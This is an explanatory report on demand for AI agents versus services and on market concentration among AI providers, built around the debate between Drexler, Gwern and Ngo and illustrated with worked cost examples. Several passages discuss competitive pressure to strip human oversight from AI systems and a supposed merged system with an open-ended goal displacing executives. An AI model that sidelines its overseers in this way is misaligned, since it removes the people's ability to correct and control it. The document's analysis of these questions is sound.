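# Whether advanced AI economies will still want agents, and how concentrated their AI providers could become

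## What counts as an agent, and what counts as a concentrated market?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a goal from a person, then chooses and carries out a series of actions towards it without waiting for approval of each one. Commercial versions are recent. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and in May it released Codex, which carries out multi-step software engineering tasks. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms add to production, while developers have moved towards systems that accept a general instruction and work out how to carry it out.

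There are two disputes about this shift, one over demand and the other over supply. If AI systems can perform almost any task on request, it is unclear why anyone would also want a system that pursues goals on its own. Training the most capable models is also expensive, and if only a few firms can afford it, they may set the terms on which everyone else gets AI.

Both disputes concern an advanced AI economy, meaning one in which AI systems can do most cognitive work. Cognitive work here means the reading, writing, calculating, designing and negotiating that people now do at desks. An economy can meet this definition regardless of how much of that work people hand over to AI systems, in what form, or to how many suppliers.

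### An office move by tool, service, workflow and agent

Suppose a company of 80 people has leased a new office and must leave its old one by the end of March. The office manager has to hire a removal firm, plan the floor, transfer the internet connection, and tell the bank and suppliers about the move.

She could use AI as a tool, a system that helps a person while they control each step and decision. She drafts a letter to the landlord, and the system improves her wording. When she asks what she has forgotten, it suggests the fire inspection. She sends the letter and books the inspection herself.

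She could also buy separate AI services. An AI service performs a bounded task on request and returns a result. One service might read four removal quotes and return a comparison, while another turns the room measurements into a desk plan. Each does a whole piece of work without her help, but she decides which piece comes next and what to do with the result. The difference between a tool and a service is small, and she can use the same chatbot as both in one morning.

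A relocation firm that handles such moves every week has reason to build a fixed workflow, which is a sequence of AI services and ordinary software whose steps someone has decided in advance. When a signed lease arrives, one service extracts the address and date, software requests quotes from three listed removal firms, a second service compares the replies, and software books the cheapest. Nobody approves any of the steps. But if another tenant has reserved the goods lift that weekend, the workflow either stops or books the vans anyway, unless its designer planned for that problem.

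The manager gives an agent an outcome to achieve: move us by 31 March, for under $60,000, without losing a working day. The agent then takes steps that no one wrote down beforehand. It asks for quotes, learns about the lift, shifts the move by a week, finds that the first removal firm is busy then, hires another and pays the deposit.

A general agent is one that can pursue open-ended goals across many kinds of task. The same system might handle a company's hiring, its tax affairs, or a standing instruction to keep running costs down. Hadfield and Koh borrow an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent is asked to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. That goal is not wholly open-ended, since it has a budget and a target, but the agent chooses the product, supplier, price and advertising.

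| | Who chooses the next step | Who acts | How open the goal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The manager | The manager | The manager holds the goal; the system handles the question in front of it |
| Separate AI services | The manager | The service does its task; the manager acts on the result | Closed: one task, one result |
| Fixed workflow | The designer, in advance | The software | Closed: one kind of job, done one way |
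| Agent | The agent | The agent | A stated outcome, with the route left open |
| General agent | The agent | The agent | Open-ended, across many kinds of task |

### Autonomy is one thing and an open-ended goal another

Outside this scheme, people use the word "agent" loosely. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition and quote two leading developers who stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes systems in which large language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The relocation firm's workflow plausibly meets the first description, since it finishes the job without help, but it fails the second because the designer fixed the path. Anthropic uses this distinction to separate workflows from agents,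 but notes that some of its customers call both of them agents. Any count of firms that "use agents" therefore depends on the definition chosen.

People who argue about demand for agents often confuse autonomy, which means acting without approval of each step, with having an open-ended goal. A system can have one without the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate them on separate six-level scales. At the bottom of the autonomy scale, a system can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates. In the middle, it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical decisions, and at the top it performs every task without oversight. The scale of goal complexity starts with no goal and rises to goals that the system must split into many subgoals and balance against one another. At the top, the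 system can interpret underspecified objectives and generate its own goal structures without limit. The office move belongs somewhere in the upper middle of the goal complexity scale, whoever or whatever carries it out.

A payroll program that runs every night without supervision has plenty of autonomy but a very narrow goal. A system asked to work out where the company should be in ten years would have a very broad goal, but almost no autonomy if a manager had to sign off on every letter and purchase. By the definitions above, this second system is a tool rather than an agent.

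Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish a further property, efficacy, which is the power to affect one's surroundings. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. Both may have the same goal, but the first leaves the trading to someone else.

Approval also comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades systems by the user's role, in five levels from operator to observer. At the fourth level the user is an approver, and the agent works alone until it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition the user has set, such as any payment above $5,000. At the fifth, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. This report counts systems at both levels as agents, because the user does not approve each step. One question the framework lists for the fourth level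 is how to keep users from losing interest and granting meaningless approvals, which would leave them with less control than the arrangement suggests.

Researchers sometimes have good reason to merge agency and autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats them as almost interchangeable because its experiments vary autonomy and hold the complexity of the goal constant. Buyers in a market, however, decide separately how much approval to give up and how open a goal to hand over. More autonomy saves human effort, but only by making oversight rarer or weaker, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress. A company might accept that trade-off for an office move but refuse it for a standing instruction to run its finances.

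So evidence that firms buy agents for bounded jobs does not show that they want general agents, and an argument against general agents may not apply to bounded ones. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents a model of comprehensive AI services in which a growing set of services covers every task, but it still counts agents as one class of product that provides services.

### Costs and layers of supply

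A few terms from economics carry most of the argument about supply. A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. For a firm that sells access to an AI model, training is the main fixed cost, and the marginal cost is mostly inference, which means running the trained model to answer a request. If training costs F, each request costs c to serve, and the firm serves q requests, then

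average cost per request = F/q + c.

In an invented example, training a model costs $1 billion and serving each request costs 1 cent. The average cost per request is then 11 cents for a firm with 10 billion requests and 2 cents for a firm with 100 billion. This fall in average cost as output rises is called an economy of scale. Even if the two firms' models are equally good, the smaller firm must charge more than five times as much to break even.

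A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover. Not all fixed costs are sunk. A firm that gives up on AI can resell its chips or sublet its data centre, but it cannot recover what it spent on electricity and chip time for a training run. This makes entry risky, because a newcomer that fails loses that money.

Switching cost is whatever a customer loses or spends by moving from one provider to another. It is close to zero for the manager who had one set of quotes compared, but for the relocation firm it includes adapting the workflow to a different model and testing it again.

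AI supply has four layers, and a firm can be strong in one and absent from the next:

- Chips: the specialised processors that train and run models.
- Cloud: data centres full of those chips, which their owners rent out by the hour or under long contracts.
- Foundation models: large models that a developer trains once at high cost and then adapts to many uses.
- Applications and agents: the products that customers actually use, built on a foundation model.

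A provider here is a firm that sells access to foundation models or to agents built on them. The company pays the seller of its office-moving agent, the seller pays a model developer for access to a model, and the developer pays for computing. Some firms operate at several of these layers. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and sells applications. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A customer who runs one still needs chips but doesn't pay the developer for each request.

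### Measuring concentration

The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI: the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent, of all the firms in a market. One firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000. Many tiny firms give a figure near zero. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent,

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The leader in this market has four times the share of the smallest firm and contributes sixteen times as much to the index. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, here about three and a third.

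US authorities use the index to screen mergers. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A market divided equally among five firms meets that definition, with an HHI of 2,000, but one divided among six does not, with 1,667. The authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with a share of more than 30 per cent. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400. Their joint share would be exactly 30 per cent, so the merger would trigger the presumption only through the HHI, and the firms could still try to rebut it.

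These thresholds date from 1982. The authorities loosened them in 2010 and restored them in the Merger Guidelines of December 2023. Those guidelines continue to shape reviews, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still uses the thresholds in discussing a hospital sale announced that September.

The presumption applies only to mergers, so a firm that reaches a 40 per cent share by selling a better model does not trigger it, however high the HHI climbs. A high HHI also does not prove that a firm can raise its prices, since customers may be able to leave easily or new rivals may be close to entering. Where shares are hard to measure, the Department of Justice allows a count of significant competitors instead. This may suit AI, where revenue, users and volume of use can each give a different ranking.

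The result depends heavily on where one draws the edge of the market. Suppose that the four firms in the example sell both agents and bounded services, and that customers spend equal sums on each. In services their shares are 10, 50, 30 and 10 per cent; in agents they are 70, 10, 10 and 10. Their shares of the combined market are still 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, so it scores 3,000. Taken separately, services score 3,600 and agents 5,200. Agents and services form one market if customers treat one as a substitute for the other, which depends on what those customers want.

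### Why demand for agents bears on the number of providers

Buyers' preferences also determine what providers can charge for and how easily they can keep customers. A customer who buys bounded services can send the floor plan to one provider and the removal quotes to another, check each result and drop either provider if the work is poor. This competition pushes prices towards marginal cost, leaving little revenue to recover the cost of training a model. Buying an agent is a longer arrangement. Over a few years, the agent may build up supplier contacts, permissions to spend money and a record of the company's preferences, all of which the customer might have to rebuild if it switched providers.

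Hadfield and Koh add two possible effects. Agents may work better with others of the same type, so one firm's purchase could change which agents its trading partners want to buy. Agents may also produce training data as they work, which could lower costs for the firms that deploy the most agents and so favour concentration. Neither effect is certain, and both have much less scope in the comparison of four removal quotes.

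Market concentration can also affect sales of agents. A provider with few rivals could offer its best model only inside its own agents. Sales of agents would then rise whether or not customers preferred them to services.

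## Would general agents add anything once AI services cover every task?

Suppose the office manager can buy a service for any task she can describe, from comparing removal quotes to negotiating with the landlord. No task would then require a general agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, concluded in the report he wrote at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that a general agent would offer "no compelling value" in such a situation.

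Drexler thinks buyers can do without what he calls an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, a single opaque system that can do any intellectual task, modifies itself and pursues broad goals in the world. He still expects AI services to include stable agents with bounded tasks, such as self-driving cars. An agent that moves an office by 31 March for under $60,000 would fit his model. A system with a standing instruction to run the company would be much closer to an AGI agent.

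### From services to general capability

Drexler argues that buyers value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and care how well it does it and how much it costs. He accepts that curiosity and longstanding ambitions will lead some people to build AGI agents anyway. But he argues that military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare create demand for AI services and do not in themselves require an AGI agent.

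He then observes that no single service needs every skill. A translation system may need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, but it does not need to steer a car. An economy needs a way to add skills as people ask for new services.

Adding a skill is also work. Somebody has to find out what the client wants, then design a system, test it, put it into use, collect feedback and upgrade it. People do these tasks today with growing help from software. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these too, and developing new services becomes one of the services AI provides.

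The manager might want a forecast of how many employees would resign if the office moved across town, and find that nobody sells one. She describes what she wants. One service asks which staff records it may use, others build and test a forecasting system, and another checks the result for errors. Once she has her forecast, the development services start work for the next customer. No system needs a lasting goal of its own at any stage.

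A collection of services that can build new services can therefore come to cover any task, even though no single service can do so alone. Drexler therefore treats the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services as equivalent to the "general" in AGI. An AGI agent would have to contain the same development systems, hidden inside it. He sees no gain in combining them this way and some loss, since developers can test separate components individually, compare rival versions and use one system to look for faults in another.

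Drexler writes that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide something beyond comprehensive services has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for example as unfeasible. His services include one that coordinates all the others through a single interface and one that builds AGI agents on request, so a general agent cannot, by definition, add a task. But it could still do the same tasks faster, better or more cheaply, or spare the customer from deciding which tasks to order. And a customer who gives the coordinating service a goal, then lets it choose and call the other services without her approval, has bought an agent in the ordinary sense.

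### Learning from many deployments

Drexler thinks employees' ability to learn on the job is a misleading reason to want a general agent, because machines can pool what they learn and people mostly cannot. A self-driving car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. The manufacturer instead collects data from the whole fleet, trains an improved driving system centrally, tests it and sends it to every car.

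N systems that pool their experience can gather a given amount in 1/N of the time one system would need, and each system's share of the training cost also falls to 1/N. Suppose one office-moving agent handles 50 moves a year. It would need 20 years to see 1,000 moves, while a thousand copies that pool their records would need about a week. Each copy also needs less supervision. A person may have to advise the first copy that meets a reserved goods lift, but the developer can then pass the answer to all the others.

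Pooling experience works best for problems that many customers share. A system would not learn from pooled experience that a particular company's finance director never answers the phone, or that a particular landlord agrees to things only in person. A service could read such details from a file, so the customer does not need an agent that retrains itself, but something has to keep the file up to date. Drexler's argument here is also about how agents should learn. It leaves open how much customers should delegate to them, because a thousand copies that learn centrally can each still pursue an open-ended goal.

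### Gwern's case for systems that act

The best-known argument for the opposite view is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. It was originally a reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, rather than to Drexler. Karnofsky, who first discussed the idea in 2011, thought developers could keep even very capable AI as a tool that advises people. He divided a program's work into two steps. The program first calculates which action would score best on some measure. Then a tool explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for instance, is a tool because it ranks and displays routes but leaves the choice to the driver.

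Gwern's economic objection is that people want results. A driver wants to arrive without driving, and an investor wants the profit rather than a tip that is good for a few microseconds. He points to YouTube, which had recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It switched to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts according to the rewards that follow. The new system accounted for how a recommendation affected later viewing, and the work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

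Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose to do nothing except communicate. So the best agent should never perform worse than the best tool, and it should do better wherever action helps. He adds that this requires enough data for the agent to learn when to hold back.

The rest of his argument concerns where a system can make useful choices:

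- While computing an answer, a network can concentrate on the important parts of the input and spend longer on hard cases.
- During training, it can select which examples to learn from and how much to adjust after each one.
- In gathering data, it can request the examples about which it is most uncertain.
- In design, one system can search for a better structure for another.
- In the outside world, or a simulation of it, a system can run experiments and learn from what happens.

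A system that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose it must find the temperature above which a chemical reaction fails. If it tests random temperatures, the number of tests needed to bring its error down to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. If it chooses each test to split the remaining range in half, the number grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of one part in a thousand, that is on the order of 1,000 random tests, compared with about 10 chosen ones.

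Gwern's example of learning in an environment is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading players of the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in a set of human games. Then it played against itself, reached positions that weren't in those games, and went from professional to superhuman strength. A system that only studies a fixed set of human games can fail badly when an opponent plays a move too foolish to appear in them.

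### What each side means by "agent"

Drexler and Gwern rely on much of the same evidence. For example, both cite work from 2017 in which Zoph and colleagues used reinforcement learning to design neural networks. They agree about what the system did, but Gwern considers the search an example of agency because the system chooses among designs and learns from the results, while Drexler considers it an AI development service because the task is bounded and ends when the network is ready.

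The same goes for most of Gwern's list. He counts it as an action when a translation system gives more weight to one word than another, but the user pastes in a text, gets a translation back, and has no reason to think of the product as an agent. AlphaGo did act in its training games, but someone could sell the finished program as a service that takes a board position and returns a move. The fact that a program learned by acting doesn't directly show that customers want to buy an agent.

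Gwern claims that agents can do whatever tools can. In Drexler's model, the collection of services can likewise do whatever an agent can, because it can include the agent. Each claim follows from how its author defined the terms, and neither shows what a buyer gains. An agent that could in principle hold back when it should is useful to her only if she has reason to expect that it will.

Gwern's economic argument still holds after this sorting, but it applies mainly to tools, which need a person to carry out each step. Drexler's services can carry out the steps themselves. A self-driving car, for example, takes its passenger to the destination, which is what Gwern says people want, and it needs no goal beyond the trip.

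In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, written after several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo (2019) notes that many researchers expect to reach superhuman general AI by training agents in simulated worlds with few constraints. He doubts that such agents would stay within the limits of a task merely because their owners used them as services. Drexler had already argued that a system can acquire humanlike skills without humanlike goals, though he grants that this kind of training carries its own risks. They disagree about how trained systems will behave, so changing the terminology would not settle the question.

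### Who keeps the strategic decisions?

Competition could force buyers to give agents broad goals. Drexler thinks this will happen for tactical decisions but rarely for strategic ones. In missile defence or financial trading, whoever waits for a person to approve each action may lose. A strategy takes longer to carry out, more depends on it, and people may disagree about what counts as success. Any system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also propose excellent options for a person to choose from.

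This choice need not slow the response to events. Drexler points out that US officials have planned and revised nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy allows for an immediate counterstrike. Similarly, a board of directors could approve a plan that lets software respond at once to a rival's price cut. In an emergency nobody had planned for, a decision maker could quickly pick from a short list of good options.

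Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up only part of a process. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If people account for half the time a process takes, speeding up the AI can never make the whole process more than twice as fast. Gwern gives the example of a trading firm where human oversight causes half the delay. The firm would be at a crippling disadvantage against a competitor that had removed the oversight.

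The formula supports Drexler while execution is slow. Suppose a board spends one week choosing a strategy that the company then takes 103 weeks to carry out. Removing the board would save less than 1 per cent of the time. But if AI shortens the execution to three weeks, the board's week is a quarter of the total, and the board will face such choices far more often. Strategic decisions are slow today partly because carrying them out is slow. Drexler's distinction may therefore weaken as AI improves, even if he describes present-day strategy correctly.

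People may also stop contributing anything useful to the decision. Gwern describes the history of "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by picking among moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

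Chess shows how fast human judgement can lose its value when everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Company strategy is different because it partly settles what the company is trying to achieve. The choice between steady dividends and a risky expansion depends on what the owners want, so it isn't a contest with software to find the better answer. This gives people a lasting reason to make some decisions, but far fewer than senior managers make now.

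Ngo imagines a company in which one AI system gives strategic advice, another handles execution, and the chief executive cannot improve on either. He sees no reason to keep the chief executive, and he expects companies to merge these systems into one that makes decisions and may have an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats from AI.

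Drexler's own account allows for this. He predicts that senior decision makers will keep their authority unless someone forcibly removes them, perhaps because more powerful people no longer trust them. In Ngo's example, the more powerful people are shareholders. Drexler's argument thus gives some reason to expect that people at the very top will keep control, if they can still judge the options put before them, but little reason to expect that the managers below them will.

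### Work that does not divide neatly

Drexler's model also requires that a set of separate services can match a single system in quality. Ngo doubts this, citing his own essay as an example. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, reading and general knowledge. That impression changed as he wrote. He does not see how one service could hold that understanding and pass it to another that writes the essay.

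Ngo accepts that a very capable system may have internal parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what those parts do and how they connect. The best way to divide up a kind of thinking may be one that no person would have designed. He adds that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many AI services need similar faculties, it is more efficient to share them than to build them separately for each service, and more efficient still to have one system that can pick up new tasks without retraining.

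Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Drexler's report, expected a single general agent to outperform collections of services at most tasks once someone could build one. He pointed to computer vision and language processing, where systems trained end to end, meaning directly from input to final output, overtook systems that researchers had assembled from hand-designed stages. Shah agreed with Drexler that collections of services would come first, since structured approaches need less computing and work earlier.

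Drexler expected end-to-end training to stay confined to focused tasks. Researchers at the time struggled to transfer what a system had learned even between similar video games. He thought it implausible that training a single system in both witty conversation and skilful driving would be the best approach. He also noted that engineers already divide their work into stages. To design an aircraft, they turn a client's wishes into specifications, generate candidate designs, simulate them, score them and start again. A single system that did all this would still need those stages, even if they were hidden inside it.

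Some work can clearly be divided among services, as the four removal quotes show. Coordinating the services is a harder case. A company with thousands of services needs something to decide which ones to call, in what order, and what to do when two results conflict. Ngo calls this an overseer service. He expects that it would need broad knowledge of the world and very good planning, and that its tasks would be almost unlimited in length, which makes it hard to regard as a bounded service. As Ngo anticipates, Drexler could answer that the overseer itself consists of smaller services. The question would then be whether the divided overseer works as well as an undivided one.

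Ngo disagrees with Drexler less than it may appear. He finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman general system. In a later comment that the blog Astral Codex Ten printed in *Open Thread 208*, he said they differ on modularity, since Drexler expects systems made of separate parts while Ngo expects unified ones.

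### What general-purpose models changed

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2. Since then, developers have built foundation models that can each translate, converse, summarise and write programs. Their breadth goes against the report's expectation that broad ability would come from combining systems with distinct skills. It supports Shah's view that one broadly trained system can beat an assembly of specialists, though it does not show that the system has to be an agent.

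The economics of training explain much of the change. In 2023, one critic of the report illustrated this with hypothetical figures. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, automating a hundred tasks costs $100 trillion. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all one hundred cost only about $1.1 trillion. Drexler had expected developers to reuse components, so he was not committed to the view that each task would be automated separately, but he did not foresee how much of the work a single shared model would do.

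Specialisation persists because a large general model costs more to run than a small one. A company that translates millions of product descriptions has reason to use a smaller model trained for translation, while a company with varied, unpredictable tasks has more use for a general one. A single general model can also act as a legal researcher in one product and a programmer in another, after some extra training or with different instructions.

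Developers can turn such a model into an agent by running it in a loop. Software sends the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns an action, such as requesting a quote, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The series of calls is an agent, even though each call is a bounded service. With a broad enough goal, it is a general agent, although perhaps not a reliable one.

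This affects a less noticed part of Drexler's case. He argued in 2019 that AGI agents would be harder to build than equally capable services and would add little value, so few people would have reason to build them. His AGI agents modified themselves. A model run in a loop need not do that, and for general agents in this looser sense, most of the effort has already gone into the model. Making an agent dependable over hundreds of steps takes further work and training, but trying one out costs little, so a modest advantage over services may now be enough to create a market.

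In a reply to Gwern, the computer scientist Boaz Barak uses the distinction between model and agent. He accepts that agents will be useful and does not claim that a person must supervise every step. He argues that training a model to make predictions from a fixed body of data is a very efficient way to turn computing into intelligence. He compares the resulting model to a forklift, and estimates that this training accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computing spent on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. A light "adapter" then turned the model into a chatbot.

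This is good evidence against the strongest version of Gwern's claim, since a model that had never acted in the world became widely capable. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 imitated agents after learning only to predict text, although he classes such imitation as a form of reinforcement learning. Barak's percentage does not apply to models whose developers devote much of their computing to training by trial and reward. The more such training improves models at mathematics or programming, the stronger Gwern's argument about learning looks, but customers can still buy the improved model as a service.

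Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought the report's abstract model still fitted well, although the technology had developed in a way he had not anticipated. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but now wrote that general abilities make it easier to fill specialised roles. He conceded that language models significantly but not decisively weakened his argument about the complexity of general agents. He also thought such agents were easier to develop than he had believed, and likely to be developed. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable or safer than a structured group of task-focused ones.

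| Expectation in 2019 | How it compares with systems today |
|---|---|
| People will obtain AI as services that perform tasks | Holds. Customers pay for access to models that translate, summarise or write code on request |
| Developers will improve systems centrally and keep products stable in use | Largely holds. Developers train and test new versions, and a customer's use does not normally retrain the model |
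| AI will speed up AI research without one system that rewrites itself | Holds so far. Developers use models, including some that they run as coding agents, to help build later models |
| Broad ability will come from combining systems with distinct skills | Fails for the models themselves. Holds in part for products, which combine models with search, databases and other software |
| General agents will be harder to build than services of equal ability | Fails in part. The same model can serve as either, but long and open-ended work demands more reliability |
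| Senior people will keep strategic decisions | Undecided. Present systems have not yet put leaders under the pressure that Ngo describes |

Together, the first and fifth rows show that developers sell general models as services, which customers or other firms then run as agents. Neither side quite predicted this. Drexler was right that selling general capability does not require selling an agent, and Gwern was right that people would want to go from advice to action. In his 2023 review, Drexler expected the services that deal directly with people to interpret their intentions, coordinate other models and eventually do the work of a well-behaved general agent. He thought that building them from separate parts would still make them easier to monitor and correct. By then, his view differed from Ngo's only on how such a system works inside and how safely it fails, which a customer may hardly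 notice when buying it.

### Goals that no one has turned into tasks

A service starts with a request, so someone has to know what to request. Suleyman's example of turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform doesn't specify the tasks involved. Services could help identify them by proposing products, estimating demand and drafting advertisements. But the owner would have to collect each result and request the next task, or leave that to a coordinating system that acted as her agent.

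Such an agent may be worth far more to its owner than to the economy, as a reader of Drexler's 2023 review objected. Suppose the first seller to notice a local shortage of office chairs can make a $10,000 profit, and some seller using ordinary services would notice it by Friday. An agent that watches the market all night finds it on Monday. Buyers benefit from getting their chairs four days sooner, but the agent's owner gets the whole $10,000, most of which another seller would otherwise have earned. She has a good reason to pay for the agent, and her rivals then have a reason to buy one too, even if the sellers as a group gain almost nothing.

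Drexler's claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value therefore fits the economy as a whole better than it fits this seller. His report does mention "money-maximizers" among the highly adaptive agents that people might well build, and warns that they present particularly difficult problems. But the seller may not need a general agent. She could give an agent a budget, a list of permitted products and an end date, and still beat a rival who checks the market once a week. Looser limits would let the agent pursue more opportunities but also lose more of her money before she noticed.

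## When does it pay to hand a task to an agent?

The seller who gave her agent looser limits risked losing money before she noticed. Every buyer of an agent faces a similar tradeoff. Delegating a job saves a person's time, but the buyer pays a fee, spends time checking the result, and accepts that the check will miss some mistakes.

The following comparison is this report's own and uses invented figures. Suppose the office manager is arranging a colleague's business trip, and her time costs the company $60 an hour. The job takes her 1.5 hours with an AI tool that suggests flights and hotels but leaves the booking to her. The tool's fee is $2, so the trip costs $92 to arrange. One trip in a hundred contains a mistake that nobody notices until the colleague is travelling, such as a hotel room for the wrong night.

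An agent will do the whole job for $15. The manager spends 0.3 hours checking its bookings, which costs $18. The agent gets 15 per cent of trips wrong. The manager catches four fifths of those and arranges them again with the tool, which adds 0.12 × $92, or about $11, to the average cost of a trip. The remaining 3 per cent of trips go ahead with a mistake.

If L is the loss from an undetected mistake, the expected costs per trip are

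tool: 92 + 0.01L

agent: 15 + 18 + 11 + 0.03L = 44 + 0.03L.

The agent is cheaper until L reaches about $2,400. A night in the wrong hotel costs less than that, while a missed meeting about a large contract may cost far more. If the agent failed on only 5 per cent of trips, its cost would be about 37 + 0.01L. It would then let through no more mistakes than the tool does, and would be cheaper at every L. (Both agent formulas ignore the small chance that a trip arranged a second time is also wrong. Counting it lowers the first threshold to about $2,260, and the better agent would lose its advantage only at losses above roughly $138,000.)

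| Expected cost per trip | L = $0 | L = $500 | L = $2,400 | L = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | $92 | $97 | $116 | $192 |
| Agent, 15% failures, checked | $44 | $59 | $116 | $344 |
| Agent, 15% failures, unchecked | $15 | $90 | $375 | $1,515 |
| Agent, 5% failures, checked | $37 | $42 | $61 | $137 |
| Agent, 5% failures, unchecked | $15 | $40 | $135 | $515 |

How well the manager checks the work matters as much as how good the agent is. If she caught only half of the first agent's failures, the threshold would fall from $2,400 to about $800. If she caught 95 per cent of them, the same agent would be cheaper at every L.

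### When a better agent leaves the company worse off

The table also shows that checking the first agent's work pays only if a mistake would cost more than about $240. For the better agent, that threshold rises to about $540.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a general version of this decision. A worker can do a task herself, delegate it and check the result with as much effort as she likes, or delegate it and not check. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. Her expected benefit changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates, so she almost always does best by delegating all of them or none. A very small change in how well she checks can therefore switch her best choice from one to the other.

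In their model, the worker makes this choice based on her own costs, which can differ from her employer's. Suppose a bad trip costs the company $2,000 but costs the office manager only $400 in apologies and rebooking, and that she weighs fees and hours as the company would. With the first agent, she checks every trip, and the company's expected cost is $104. With the better agent, not checking saves her about $6 a trip, so she stops. The share of trips that go wrong unnoticed rises from 3 to 5 per cent, and the company's expected cost rises to $115, even though the agent is three times as reliable.

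Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen to fully rational workers who know exactly how good the AI is. A better AI improves results for some workers and worsens them for others, depending on how well each can check the AI's work. A company that buys a better agent may therefore need to change what it asks of its staff.

### Jobs that recur

A company with many similar trips could instead use a fixed workflow. Suppose a workflow for travel to its factory costs $6,000 to set up and $4 a run. If we ignore losses from mistakes (L = 0) but still count the agent's checks, n trips cost 6,000 + 4n with the workflow and 44n with the first agent. The workflow is cheaper for more than 150 trips.

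Most of the workflow's cost is in building it, and this is the kind of work that Drexler expected AI services to take over. If AI cuts the set-up cost to $300, the workflow is cheaper from the eighth trip. Better agents push this threshold back only slightly:

| Agent the workflow competes with | Cost per run | Workflow cheaper from, at $6,000 set-up | At $300 set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% failures, checked | $44 | 150 runs | 8 runs |
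| 5% failures, checked | $37 | 184 runs | 10 runs |
| No failures, still checked | $33 | 207 runs | 11 runs |
| Unchecked | $15 | 546 runs | 28 runs |

How much work this takes from agents depends on how often jobs repeat. Suppose a company has 10 kinds of job that each come up 200 times, 40 kinds that each come up 20 times and 200 kinds that each come up twice, or 3,200 jobs in all. At a set-up cost of $6,000, workflows are worthwhile only for the first group, and agents do the other 1,200 jobs, or 37.5 per cent. At $300, workflows are worthwhile for the second group too, and agents do the remaining 400 jobs, or 12.5 per cent. Replacing the first agent with the one that fails 5 per cent of the time changes neither share. Agents could still do more work in total if lower costs led the company to attempt more jobs.

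So agents suit rare, varied tasks whose results are easy to check, while fixed workflows suit frequent ones. Even for frequent trips, someone has to repair the workflow or use an agent when the factory's usual hotel closes. An agent that has booked the same trip several times could also commission a workflow and then handle only the exceptions.

The comparison has so far left out a drawback of rare tasks, which is that they take time to explain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats a task of size E as a collection of decisions, some of which the agent can infer from what it already knows. The person has to supply the rest, which takes effort of roughly νE, where ν is the novel share. This share is close to zero for routine work, but for novel work the briefing grows in proportion to the task. In the travel example, the first agent has a $48 advantage over the tool when L is zero, and 48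 extra minutes of briefing would eliminate it.

A buyer can keep the briefing short when a task is rare for them but common across many buyers, such as applying for a visa to Kazakhstan, because the agent's developer can pool those buyers' experience.

### How reliability changes with the length of the task

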